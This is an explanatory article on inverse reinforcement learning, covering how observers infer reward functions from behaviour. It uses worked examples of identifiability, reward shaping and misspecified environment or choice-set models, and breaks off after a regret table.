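# Inferring human preferences from behaviour when the models of the environment and of human rationality are wrong

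## What does it mean to infer what a person values from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone values from what they do. It reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program is given a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) and searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function from it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the name for both the problem and the methods for solving it. Engineers use these methods to train robots from demonstrations, and economists use closely related methods to forecast how people will respond to a new tax. Some AI researchers hope to teach machines human values this way.

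People make the same kind of inference informally all the time. A person leaves home on a Saturday morning and walks to a café, and a neighbour concludes that they want a coffee. The neighbour is probably right, but is assuming that the person could have gone somewhere else, that going to the café is a way of getting coffee, that the person thought the café was open, and that they choose well enough for their choices to reflect what they want. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post about IRL with wrong models, imagine that the café has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew this will conclude that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also warn that an observer who wrongly thinks a person can take some action may conclude that the person places a high value on not taking it.

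### Writing the assumptions down

A computer needs these assumptions stated explicitly, usually as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the standard definition. An MDP has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a starting state, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

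On the Saturday walk, the person starts at home and can walk to the café or the park. The café is open with probability 0.8. If it is open, the person buys a coffee, worth 5 to them, and if it is closed, they go home with nothing. The park has two paths, one by the lake and one through the woods, each worth 3. Getting to either place is worth 0, and γ is 0.9.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions, one more quantity is useful, the Q-value, which is the total discounted reward that the person can expect if they take an action now and choose as well as possible afterwards:

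Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], where V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′.

For the café this comes to 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 3.6, and for the park 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The 3.6 depends on both how much the person likes coffee and the café's opening hours. The person's choices reflect this combined value, so an observer who wants to infer only the liking for coffee has to get the opening hours from somewhere else.

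In IRL, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition function and the discount factor, has a record of which actions the person took in which states, and has to find the reward function R. This assumes that the observer already has a complete model of the environment. Steinhardt and Evans think that assumption is reasonable when an expert parks a car, since a simulator can supply the dynamics and sensors can log the steering and braking. It fails for videos or history books, because the observer isn't given a transition function and the record isn't divided into states and actions. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow counts as an action that reveals his values is a contentious question about mental processes, but an observer who used an off-the-shelf program to label actions in video would get an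 answer without anyone having thought about the question.

### From values to behaviour

The observer also needs a behavioural model, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Skalse and Abate name the three most common models.

The simplest model is optimality, in which the person always takes an action with the highest Q-value. In the example, they go to the café every Saturday, so a single trip to the park contradicts the model. If the record contains trips to both places, the model fits only if the two are exactly equal in value (with the park at 3, a coffee must be worth exactly 3.75). That is an odd conclusion about someone who goes to the café most weeks.

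Boltzmann rationality softens this. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over the available actions a′.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the option they value more. The person in the example goes to the café 71% of the time with β = 1, 94% with β = 3, and 50% with β = 0. When β is above zero, the person still makes mistakes, but the more value a mistake would lose them, the less likely they are to make it.

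Maximum causal entropy puts the randomness into the objective. Entropy, H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how spread out a choice is, and the model says that the person maximises discounted reward plus 1/β times the entropy of their choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the resulting policy. With β put back into their formulas, it is

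π(a | s) = exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)]),

where Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V_soft(s′)] and V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a)).

For a one-off choice, this is the same as the Boltzmann rule. The two rules differ when choices follow one another, because a "soft" maximum rises with the number of decent options. The park's two paths are worth 3 each, but with β = 1, having two of them raises the park's soft value to log(2e³) ≈ 3.69. Discounted, that is 3.32 against the café's 3.6, and the probability of going to the café drops to 57%.

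The formula comes from a method for learning the reward, which is assumed to be a weighted sum of features, such as coffees drunk and walks taken. Many policies would produce the same average number of coffees and walks as the record shows. The method picks the one with the highest causal entropy, because an observer should not assume structure that the data do not require. Gleave and Toyer show that the weights enforcing this match act as the weights of a reward function. The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights, computes the soft policy, counts the features that this policy would produce, and compares them with the record. If the person drinks more coffee than the policy predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on coffee. It repeats these steps until the counts agree.

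"Causal" means that each action depends only on the past, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. An earlier version of the method maximised the entropy of whole histories, including chance events, and Gleave and Toyer show that extending its formula to uncertain environments produces a model of a risk-seeker. The extended formula treats luck as something the person can choose. In the example, it gives the café 71% instead of 57%, and it implies that the person will find the café open on more than 99% of trips, when the true figure is 80%.

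### Running the model backwards

With a behavioural model in hand, Bayes' rule does the inversion:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) P(R).

P(R) is the probability the observer gave each reward function before seeing the behaviour, and P(behaviour | R) is the probability of that behaviour under the behavioural model if R is the true reward function. Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses, that coffee is worth 5 to the person or that it is worth 2, and initially thinks them equally likely. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the probability of a trip to the café is 71% if the first hypothesis is true and 22% if the second is. After seeing one trip, the observer is 76% confident in the first hypothesis, and after three trips in a row, 97% confident.

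Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, work this out for general priors and policies. The probability of a full record depends on both the actions, such as how likely the person was to set off for the café, and the transitions, such as how likely the café was to be open. They point out that when the observer knows the dynamics, the transition terms are the same for every reward function and cancel, leaving only the product of the action probabilities. The dynamics still matter, because every Q-value, and therefore every action probability, depends on them.

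The Bayesian version has the advantage of keeping all the reward functions that fit, with a weight for each, whereas maximum causal entropy returns a single estimate. But according to Gleave and Toyer, the Bayesian version is hard to scale beyond small problems. This is largely why methods based on causal entropy became more popular.

### Two literatures with one formula

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before machine learning researchers did. Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory in 1938 to study consumers through their purchases, since nobody could measure their utility directly. Economists later modelled choices that unfold over time. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to Iskhakov's teaching notes on the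 paper, a bus came in each month and Zurcher either did ordinary maintenance or replaced the engine. Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has two loops. The outer loop tries out values for the unknown preferences, and the inner loop solves the whole decision problem for each trial value, to see how well the implied choices match Zurcher's. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models.

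In machine learning, Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which already cited Rust. Two years later, Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended them for learning a skill from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two traditions and find that they use nearly the same mathematics. In the economic model, the person always takes the best action, but part of the reward is visible only to them (their knee hurts, or a friend is in the park), so their choices look random to an observer. If these unseen parts follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and are independent from one occasion to the next, then the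 choice probabilities are identical to those of maximum causal entropy, and the entropy bonus equals the average value of what the observer cannot see. Bayesian IRL in its original form differs slightly because it puts the ordinary Q-value into the exponential where the other two use the soft one, which is why the figures of 71% and 57% differ.

The models agree on formulas but disagree about what the randomness is, and this matters for inferring what a person values. Suppose that the person goes to the park on 43% of Saturdays and to the café on the rest. Rawat and Rust describe Bayesian IRL as treating departures from the best option as errors of optimisation, and Gleave and Toyer similarly read the entropy bonus as a way to model random mistakes. If the park visits are mistakes, an assistant that steered the person to the café every week would be helping. Dynamic discrete choice instead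 treats each visit as the right decision, made for reasons that the observer missed, in which case the assistant would be getting in the way. Observing more Saturdays will not settle which reading is right, because the entropy model and the economic model assign the same probabilities to everything the person might do.

Russell later proposed IRL as a way to make advanced AI safe. His slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, call for machines that have the sole objective of realising human values, start out uncertain about what those values are, and treat human behaviour as the best source of information about them. The Future of Life Institute describes the formal version, a two-player game in which the robot exists to satisfy a person whose wishes it does not know and has to learn by watching. Russell did not think this learning would be simple, and the slides also describe people as irrational,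 inconsistent, weak-willed and computationally limited.

### Copying a person and understanding one

How much the assumptions matter depends on what the observer wants the reward function for. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitating a person's behaviour from learning the person's actual preferences. For imitation, the reward function only has to reproduce the behaviour and need not correspond to anything the person cares about.

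Good prediction is enough for imitation, and IRL can predict well. Rawat and Rust report that an early maximum entropy model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data it had not seen. But they also give a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly and explains nothing, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the person with the 57% habit, that reward is −0.56 for heading to the café and −0.84 for heading to the park. Under the maximum causal entropy model, these numbers reproduce every Saturday's odds exactly. Suppose the café then cuts its hours and is open only one time in five. A person who follows that model, and who values coffee at 5 and the paths at 3, will go there about 8% of the time. The logarithmic reward still predicts 57%, because it was calculated from the person's old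 habit and does not include the value of coffee.

Steinhardt and Evans give a starker example, in which someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system based on the assumption that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their daily actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that identifies the goal but gets some detail of the plan slightly wrong may well score lower, so judging systems only by predictive accuracy can favour the wrong explanation.

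Shah notes in *What is ambitious value learning?* that imitation can also at best match human performance, whereas a system that knew what people care about could do better for them than they do for themselves. To do better, the system has to know which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, and that knowledge comes from the behavioural model. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did obtain policies that satisfied the observed agent's preferences better than the agent's own policy did, but they had assumed that the agent acted nearly optimally, in a sense they could write down.

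Two problems can keep the observer from finding the right explanation. The first is partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well even with correct assumptions and unlimited data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the IRL problem ill-posed for this reason. In the Boltzmann version of the example, a person who values coffee at 5 and the paths at 3 behaves exactly like one who values coffee at 6.25 and the paths at 4. The second is misspecification, which means that the observer's model does not allow for the true process. Suppose that the café never closes and the person knows this, but the observer still believes it has an 80% chance of being open. The person would spend 71% of Saturdays at the café, and even an observer who knew that the paths were worth 3 would conclude that coffee was worth 5, when its true value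 is 4. With partial identifiability alone, the observer can report a set of answers that includes the truth, whereas misspecification can lead to a single false answer that the observer becomes surer of with more data. Skalse and Abate doubt that any behavioural model of people will ever be entirely free of misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains.

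## How much can behaviour reveal if every assumption is correct?

Suppose the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational, the observer knows β, γ and the transition function, and the record is long enough to determine the person's policy in every state. The observer still cannot work out the reward function, because many reward functions produce the same policy.

The Boltzmann formula shows why. Dividing the probability of one action by the probability of another cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

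log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)].

The policy therefore determines the differences between Q-values in the same state, but not the Q-values themselves. If the person goes to the café on 71% of Saturdays and to the park on the rest, an observer who knows that β = 1 can conclude that the café is worth 0.9 more than the park. The true values of 3.6 and 2.7 fit this, but so do 13.6 and 12.7. The same equation holds for maximum causal entropy, with soft Q-values in place of ordinary ones.

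A person who never made mistakes would reveal even less, since the observer would learn which action was best but not by how much. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that a constant reward, which makes every action equally good, could then explain the behaviour. A reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else would also fit.

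Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of equations that behaviour provides. With n states and k actions, a policy contains n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and each of these numbers gives one equation. The unknowns are the discount factor, n²k transition probabilities and n(k − 1) rewards, if one reward in each state is taken as given. With ten states and four actions, that makes 431 unknowns and only 30 equations. An observer who already knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, but none of the rewards, still has 40 rewards to find from 30 equations. Cao and colleagues show that one number per state always remains undetermined.

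### False rewards that fit perfectly

The logarithmic reward from the previous section, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), is one product of this freedom. For β = 1, Rawat and Rust give its relation to the true reward:

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s),

where p(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability and V is the soft value of a state. For the person who goes to the café 57% of the time, setting off for the café has a true reward of 0, what follows is worth 3.60 after discounting, and being at home with both options open is worth 4.16. The formula gives 0 + 3.60 − 4.16 = −0.56, which is the logarithm of 57%. The estimator has moved everything the person looks forward to into the reward for setting off.

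The observer can do the same with any other function of the state in place of V. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s).

This is potential shaping, and h is the potential. The person gains a state's potential on entering the state and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a long sequence of steps these amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the person cannot change.

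The algebra confirms this. Suppose that shaping lowers the value of each state by h(s), so that V_h(s) = V(s) − h(s). Then

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s).

The Q-value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, h(s). The best Q-value, or the soft maximum, therefore also falls by h(s), as the calculation assumed. The differences between actions don't change, so the policy doesn't either, whether the person is perfectly optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximising causal entropy. For the entropy model, Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that in a fixed environment every reward function that fits the policy is a shaped version of the true one. The n free numbers are the n values of the potential.

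A small example shows how this can go wrong. From state s, action L leads to state x and action R leads to state y. Both x and y are absorbing, so the person never leaves them. The true reward is 1 for taking L and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Shaping this reward with h(x) = −1 and h = 0 elsewhere changes the reward for L to 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1. Each step spent in x now earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, so staying there for ever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

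| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking L | 1 | 0.1 |
| Taking R | 0 | 0 |
| Each step in x | 0 | 0.1 |
| Each step in y | 0 | 0 |
| Q-values of L and R, original destinations | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Q-values of L and R, destinations swapped | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

In the original environment, both reward functions favour L by 1, so with β = 1 they both imply that the person takes L 73% of the time. If L now leads to y and R leads to x, the true reward still favours L by 1, so the person still takes it 73% of the time. The shaped reward now favours R by 0.8, which implies that the person takes L only 31% of the time. This prediction is wrong because the person likes taking L, while the observer has concluded that they mostly like being in x. Nobody could tell these two preferences apart in the original environment, because L always led to x.

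Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, which warns that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy. A model fitted to the old rules may therefore fail under the new policy, which is when it is needed.

The failure in the example depends on how the observer writes down the reward. In Ng, Harada and Russell's original 1999 definition of shaping, the adjustment depends on the state the person actually reaches. Cao and colleagues note that this version preserves the optimal policies in every environment. After the swap, it would subtract 0.9 from R's reward for landing in x, which cancels the later benefit of being there. The reward r_h(s, a) lacks this guarantee because it averages over the old destinations and attaches the result to the action.

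Allowing rewards to depend on the next state does not solve the observer's problem, however. In the original record, the person never takes L and lands in y, so the observer cannot learn from it how much the person would like that. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses this additional ambiguity, which Cao and colleagues exclude by letting rewards depend only on states and actions.

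### Fixing one reward in each state

Economists often get around the problem with an assumption. In each state they choose an anchor action, whose reward they treat as known. This supplies the n missing numbers. If a_s is the anchor action in state s, the formula for the causal entropy policy rearranges to

V(s) = r(s, a_s) − (1/β) log π(a_s | s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a_s) V(s′).

The observer knows everything in this equation except V. Each state gives one equation, so there are n linear equations in n unknowns, and they have exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. From V, the observer can calculate the Q-value of each anchor action, and then use the choice probabilities to find the other Q-values. Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from each Q-value gives the reward.

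Some situations have a natural anchor, an option whose reward can be set by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues on people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. A reader can always stop, and Lee and colleagues assume that stopping brings zero reward, at that moment and from then on. This assumption lets them separate how much a reader enjoys the current episode from how much they look forward to the rest of the story.

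If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, so the data cannot reveal the error. In the example with L and R, suppose the observer correctly sets the rewards for R and for staying in y to 0, but assumes each step in x is worth 0.1 when it is worth 0. Solving the equations then gives exactly the shaped reward in the table. This error of 0.1 in one anchor makes the observer predict the wrong choice after the swap. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

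### Observing the person in more than one environment

The observer can also gather more evidence to distinguish the candidates. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate the ambiguity that more observation could remove from the ambiguity that it could not. They consider a perfectly optimal person whose rewards depend only on the state. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, would not change this person's behaviour in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, on a different scale. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. They also include the constant reward in this category, since someone who is indifferent to everything might behave in any way.

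Experimental unidentifiability arises because the observer has not yet seen the person in the right environment. In Amin and Singh's example, a person in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps the person also likes another square, y, less than x, and passes through it whenever a shortest route to x allows. The observer can find out whether the person likes y, and how much, by moving the walls. If the person goes to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the observer learns something about the relative value of the two. The ambiguity between liking L and liking x is also experimental, because swapping the destinations resolves it.

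A change in the café's opening hours would also distinguish the two café-goers from the previous section, who behave identically under the old hours. The first values coffee at 5 and the paths at 3, and the second values them at 6.25 and 4. If the café opens only one Saturday in five, the first person goes there 14% of the time and the second 8%. Let c be the value of coffee and m the value of a path. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the logarithm of the odds of going to the café is 0.72c − 0.9m with the old hours and 0.18c − 0.9m with the new ones. For the first person, these equal 0.9 and −1.8. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.54c = 2.7, so c = 5, and substituting this into either equation gives m = 3.

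Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for the causal entropy model. The observer sees two policies that serve the same reward function in environments with different transition functions or discount factors. Each policy determines the reward once the value of every state is known. The two unknown value functions must therefore give the same reward for every state and action, which makes nk equations in 2n unknowns for n states and k actions. If the environments differ enough, the equations either determine the reward up to an added constant or have no solution. If they have no solution, at least one assumption is false.

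The condition for "enough" is that the two environments are value-distinguishing. This means that whenever two functions u₁ and u₂ satisfy

u₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) u₁(s′) = u₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) u₂(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. The reward is not identifiable if the observer can shape it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second and get the same result both times.

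Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test a computer can run. For each action, they write the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its rows are independent. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments, with 18 states and five actions, passed the test. A pair of 100-square grids also passed, with a random move replacing the chosen one 20% of the time in one grid and 40% in the other.

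The pair of environments with L and R fails this test, although it settles whether the person likes L or x. The person never returns to s, so the observer could raise the rewards for L and R together by any amount without changing the behaviour in either environment. The increase would matter only in a third environment where the person could stay in s or come back to it.

Rolland and colleagues prove that observing a person in more environments can never identify their full reward function if the state includes something they cannot influence, such as the weather. A person may love sunshine, but because they can't bring it about, the extra reward is the same for every action and never affects their choices. Their behaviour can show whether they prefer the park to the café when it is sunny, but not how much they like the sunshine itself. Similarly, a company's behaviour can't show how much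 it values market conditions it cannot influence.

For many purposes this gap is harmless. Rolland and colleagues show that if a third environment would add no information about the reward, any reward function that fits the behaviour in the first two gives the right policy in the third. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the person. After four environments with different wind patterns, further ones added no information about the reward. The inferred reward was still not the true one, but it produced the correct policy under a new wind pattern. It might not produce the correct policy if the person, or a machine acting for them, gained control of the wind.

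Environments that differ only slightly pass the test in theory but are of little use in practice. Suppose the observer has seen too few Saturdays and estimates that the person goes to the café 73% of the time under the old hours, when the true figure is 71%. If the new hours reduce how often the café opens from 80% of the time to 20%, this error shifts the estimated value of coffee by about 0.2. If they reduce it only to 79%, the same error shifts the estimate by more than 10. Cao and colleagues make the general point that errors in the estimated policies and transition functions can make the answer unreliable unless the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the inputs cause only small errors in the answer. Rolland and colleagues calculate how large a margin the test needs when the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities.

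### Choosing informative environments

Some environments reveal more about a person's preferences than others, so an observer who can choose the environments needs fewer of them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first also fits optimal behaviour in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first. An observer who sees the person only in the second may therefore infer a reward that fails in the first, even with unlimited data.

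Amin and Singh begin with an observer who can build any environment. To find the person's favourite state, the observer sorts the states into pairs and lets the person either stay where they are or switch to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in every other state, the person chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the person is indifferent at some α, the state is worth 1 − α on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The observer can narrow down α for all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of n/ε, where n is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error.

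Real observers have fewer options, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged some square by more than 5. When the observer saw the person's full policy in 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to 0.27. The better of two methods for picking mazes at random only reduced it to 0.97.

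In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that acts for a person and learns from its mistakes. They divide the person's reward into a part specific to the current task, which the machine knows, and a part that stays the same across tasks, such as concern for health, money and the law. For each task, the machine proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person demonstrates what they would have done.

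When the machine can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), however many states there are. When it can't, Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes instead. The machine keeps an ellipsoid of possible reward functions and acts on the one at the centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the machine fits a smaller one around the rest. If the reward has d unknown components, the machine makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. No method can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

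The machine can meet this guarantee without identifying the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine can copy the person after one demonstration, and it learns nothing more about why they act as they do. The bound also counts all mistakes equally, however harmful they are, which would matter a great deal if the unknown part of the reward concerned safety.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) presents a method for choosing the environments in which to observe a person. For each available environment, the method finds the policy that does best on average over the reward functions the observer still considers possible. It then calculates how much worse this policy would do, on average, than the best policy for someone who knew the true reward. The person acts next in the environment where this loss is largest.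 The method therefore doesn't try to learn about states that would not matter in any of the environments. In one test, a maze had three goal squares and several squares of lava. In a fixed maze, the person would have gone to the nearest goal every time and revealed nothing about the other two. After three mazes chosen by the method, the observer had located all three goals and most of the lava.

Changing the environment can be easy. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention moving objects or adding obstacles, and in driving, one could change the car or the time of day. Demonstrations are harder to get because they take up a person's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the common case in which the observer has only a fixed set of environments to choose from and wants as few demonstrations as possible. It notes that earlier work on adaptive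 design produced rewards that transferred better in experiments but offered no theoretical guarantees.

### What these results require

All of these results depend on a correct behavioural model. Amin and Singh assume a perfectly optimal person, Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues assume a model based on causal entropy, and the Bayesian method of Kleine Buening and colleagues assumes Boltzmann rationality. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this idealised model. They extend their results to a wider family of models, in which another strongly convex function replaces the entropy, but the observer must still know which function describes the person. An observer who has to learn the person's errors along with their preferences faces a further ambiguity.

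The reward function must also stay the same from one environment to the next, apart from any changes the observer knows about. Suppose the café cuts its hours in spring, just as the person starts to enjoy the park more and the value of a path to them rises from 3 to 4. An observer who combines the two seasons will conclude that coffee is worth 6.67 and a path 4.33. Both figures are wrong for both seasons, even though the value of coffee never changed.

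Finally, the observer must know the dynamics of every environment, and the person must know them too. If the person has not heard about the café's new hours, they will keep going there on 71% of Saturdays. An observer who assumes the person knows about the new hours will solve the same two equations and conclude that the person values coffee at 0 and a walk in the park at −1. The equations have an exact solution, so the observer has no sign that anything is wrong.

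## How does a wrong model of the environment create preferences that a person does not have?

An observer who misunderstands a person's surroundings can misread their choices even when the person understands those surroundings well. Suppose a commuter takes the bus to work three days in a row because the train line is closed, but the observer thinks both are running. The observer considers two hypotheses, that the bus is worth 2 more to the commuter than the train or 2 less, and starts with them equally likely. With β = 1, a commuter who prefers the bus would take it 88% of the time, and one who prefers the train would take the bus 12% of the time. Each bus trip therefore multiplies the odds that the commuter prefers the bus by e² ≈ 7.4. After three trips the odds are about 403 to 1, so the observer is 99.8% sure that the commuter prefers the bus.

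An observer who knew about the closure would have learned nothing about the commuter's preference. The bus was the only option, so the commuter would have taken it with probability 1 whatever they preferred, and the odds would have stayed even.

While the train line stays closed, the observer expects bus trips and sees them, so the mistake is hard to notice. Once the line reopens, a commuter who prefers the train by 2 will take it on 88% of days, rather than the 12% the observer expected.

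The observer does better by allowing for a train closure. If they initially give it a 10% chance, they are 88% confident after three bus trips that the commuter prefers the bus, but only 78% confident after ten trips and 55% after thirty. Someone who preferred the bus by only 2 would have taken the train now and then, so a long run of bus trips with no exceptions is evidence that the commuter had no choice. This works only because the observer assumes that the preference has a size of exactly 2. A commuter who valued the bus at 10 more than the train would almost never take the train either, and after thirty trips the observer could not distinguish them from someone with no choice.

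The opposite error is less dangerous in this example. If the observer thinks the line is closed when it is open, they will miss a real preference for the bus, but they won't infer a false one. They will also discover the error the first time the commuter takes the train, which their model rules out. When an option exists only in the observer's model, the commuter can never take it and so can't reveal the error in this way.

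### Observed and expected features

The same mechanism appears in the mathematics of any reward that is a weighted sum of features. Let φ(a) be the list of features of option a and w the list of weights, so that the reward is w · φ(a). If the person chooses option a from a choice set C, the logarithm of the probability of that choice is

log P(a) = β w · φ(a) − log Σ exp(β w · φ(a′)), summing over every a′ in C.

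The gradient of this expression, its slope with respect to each weight, shows how to change the weights to make the choice more likely:

gradient = β [φ(a) − Σ P(a′) φ(a′)].

The first term is the features of what the person chose, and the second is the features that the model predicted. Gleave and Toyer derive the same difference for sequences of choices under maximum causal entropy, with later features discounted. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same difference for the older model that assigns probabilities to whole histories. In each case, the observer raises the weight on a feature that appears more often in the person's choices than the model predicted.

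The expected feature count depends on the choice set. Here the feature is the number of bus trips, and the commuter made three. If the observer thinks that both the bus and the train are running and starts with a weight of 0, the model predicts 1.5 trips, so the weight goes up. At a weight of 2 the model predicts 2.64 trips, which is still too few, so the weight rises further. No finite weight makes the prediction reach 3, so the estimate keeps growing unless a prior penalises large weights. If the observer knows that the train isn't running, the model predicts three trips at every weight, so the gradient is zero and the weight stays at its prior value.

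An observer who wrongly believes that a person had a choice can infer a preference that the person does not have. Suppose an office manager has locked the thermostat at 17°C, but the observer thinks that a worker there chooses between 17°C and 21°C each morning. After 20 days, the observer has recorded 20 cold rooms, whereas a model that gives a cold room a weight of 0 predicts 10. With β = 1 and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable weight on a cold room is 2.1 after 20 days and 3.9 after 200. The worker may hate the cold, but each additional day raises the observer's estimate of how much they like it. An assistant that relied on this estimate would turn down the heating in the worker's home.

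If the observer knows that the worker can't change the temperature, the observed and expected counts are equal, and the record provides no evidence about whether the worker likes the cold.

For sequences of choices, Gleave and Toyer's proof that matching feature counts is equivalent to maximising likelihood also requires the recorded transitions to follow the observer's transition function. Suppose the observer knows that nobody controls the rain, but thinks that it rains on 30% of days when it rained on 50% of the days in the record. No weight on rain can change the expected number of rainy days, so an algorithm that matches counts will keep raising the weight without ever closing the gap. An observer who uses only the probabilities of the person's actions avoids this problem, because a liking for rain doesn't change those probabilities.

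### Options the person did not have

An option can be physically available without the person considering it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. A cheaper bag with more peanuts was on the shelf, but the shopper didn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

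Freedman and colleagues treat any kind of feedback, such as a demonstration, a correction or even the state in which someone leaves a room, as a choice from a set of alternatives. They classify errors about this set by how the observer's assumed set overlaps with the person's real one, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. They leave out cases in which the person picks something outside the assumed set, because the observer would notice the error and could fall back on a safe policy.

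To compare the classes, Freedman and colleagues simulated people moving through four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal. The reward depended on contact with lava, reaching the goal and the number of steps. The observer knew the weight on the goal but not the other two. In each run, the simulated person demonstrated the best path in their choice set, and the observer inferred the two unknown weights twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with the wrong one. Regret is the true reward of the observer's plan with the real set minus the true reward of its plan with the wrong set. Each class had 24 runs.

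| Class | Observer's assumed set | Best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller than the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger than the person's | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger than the person's | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

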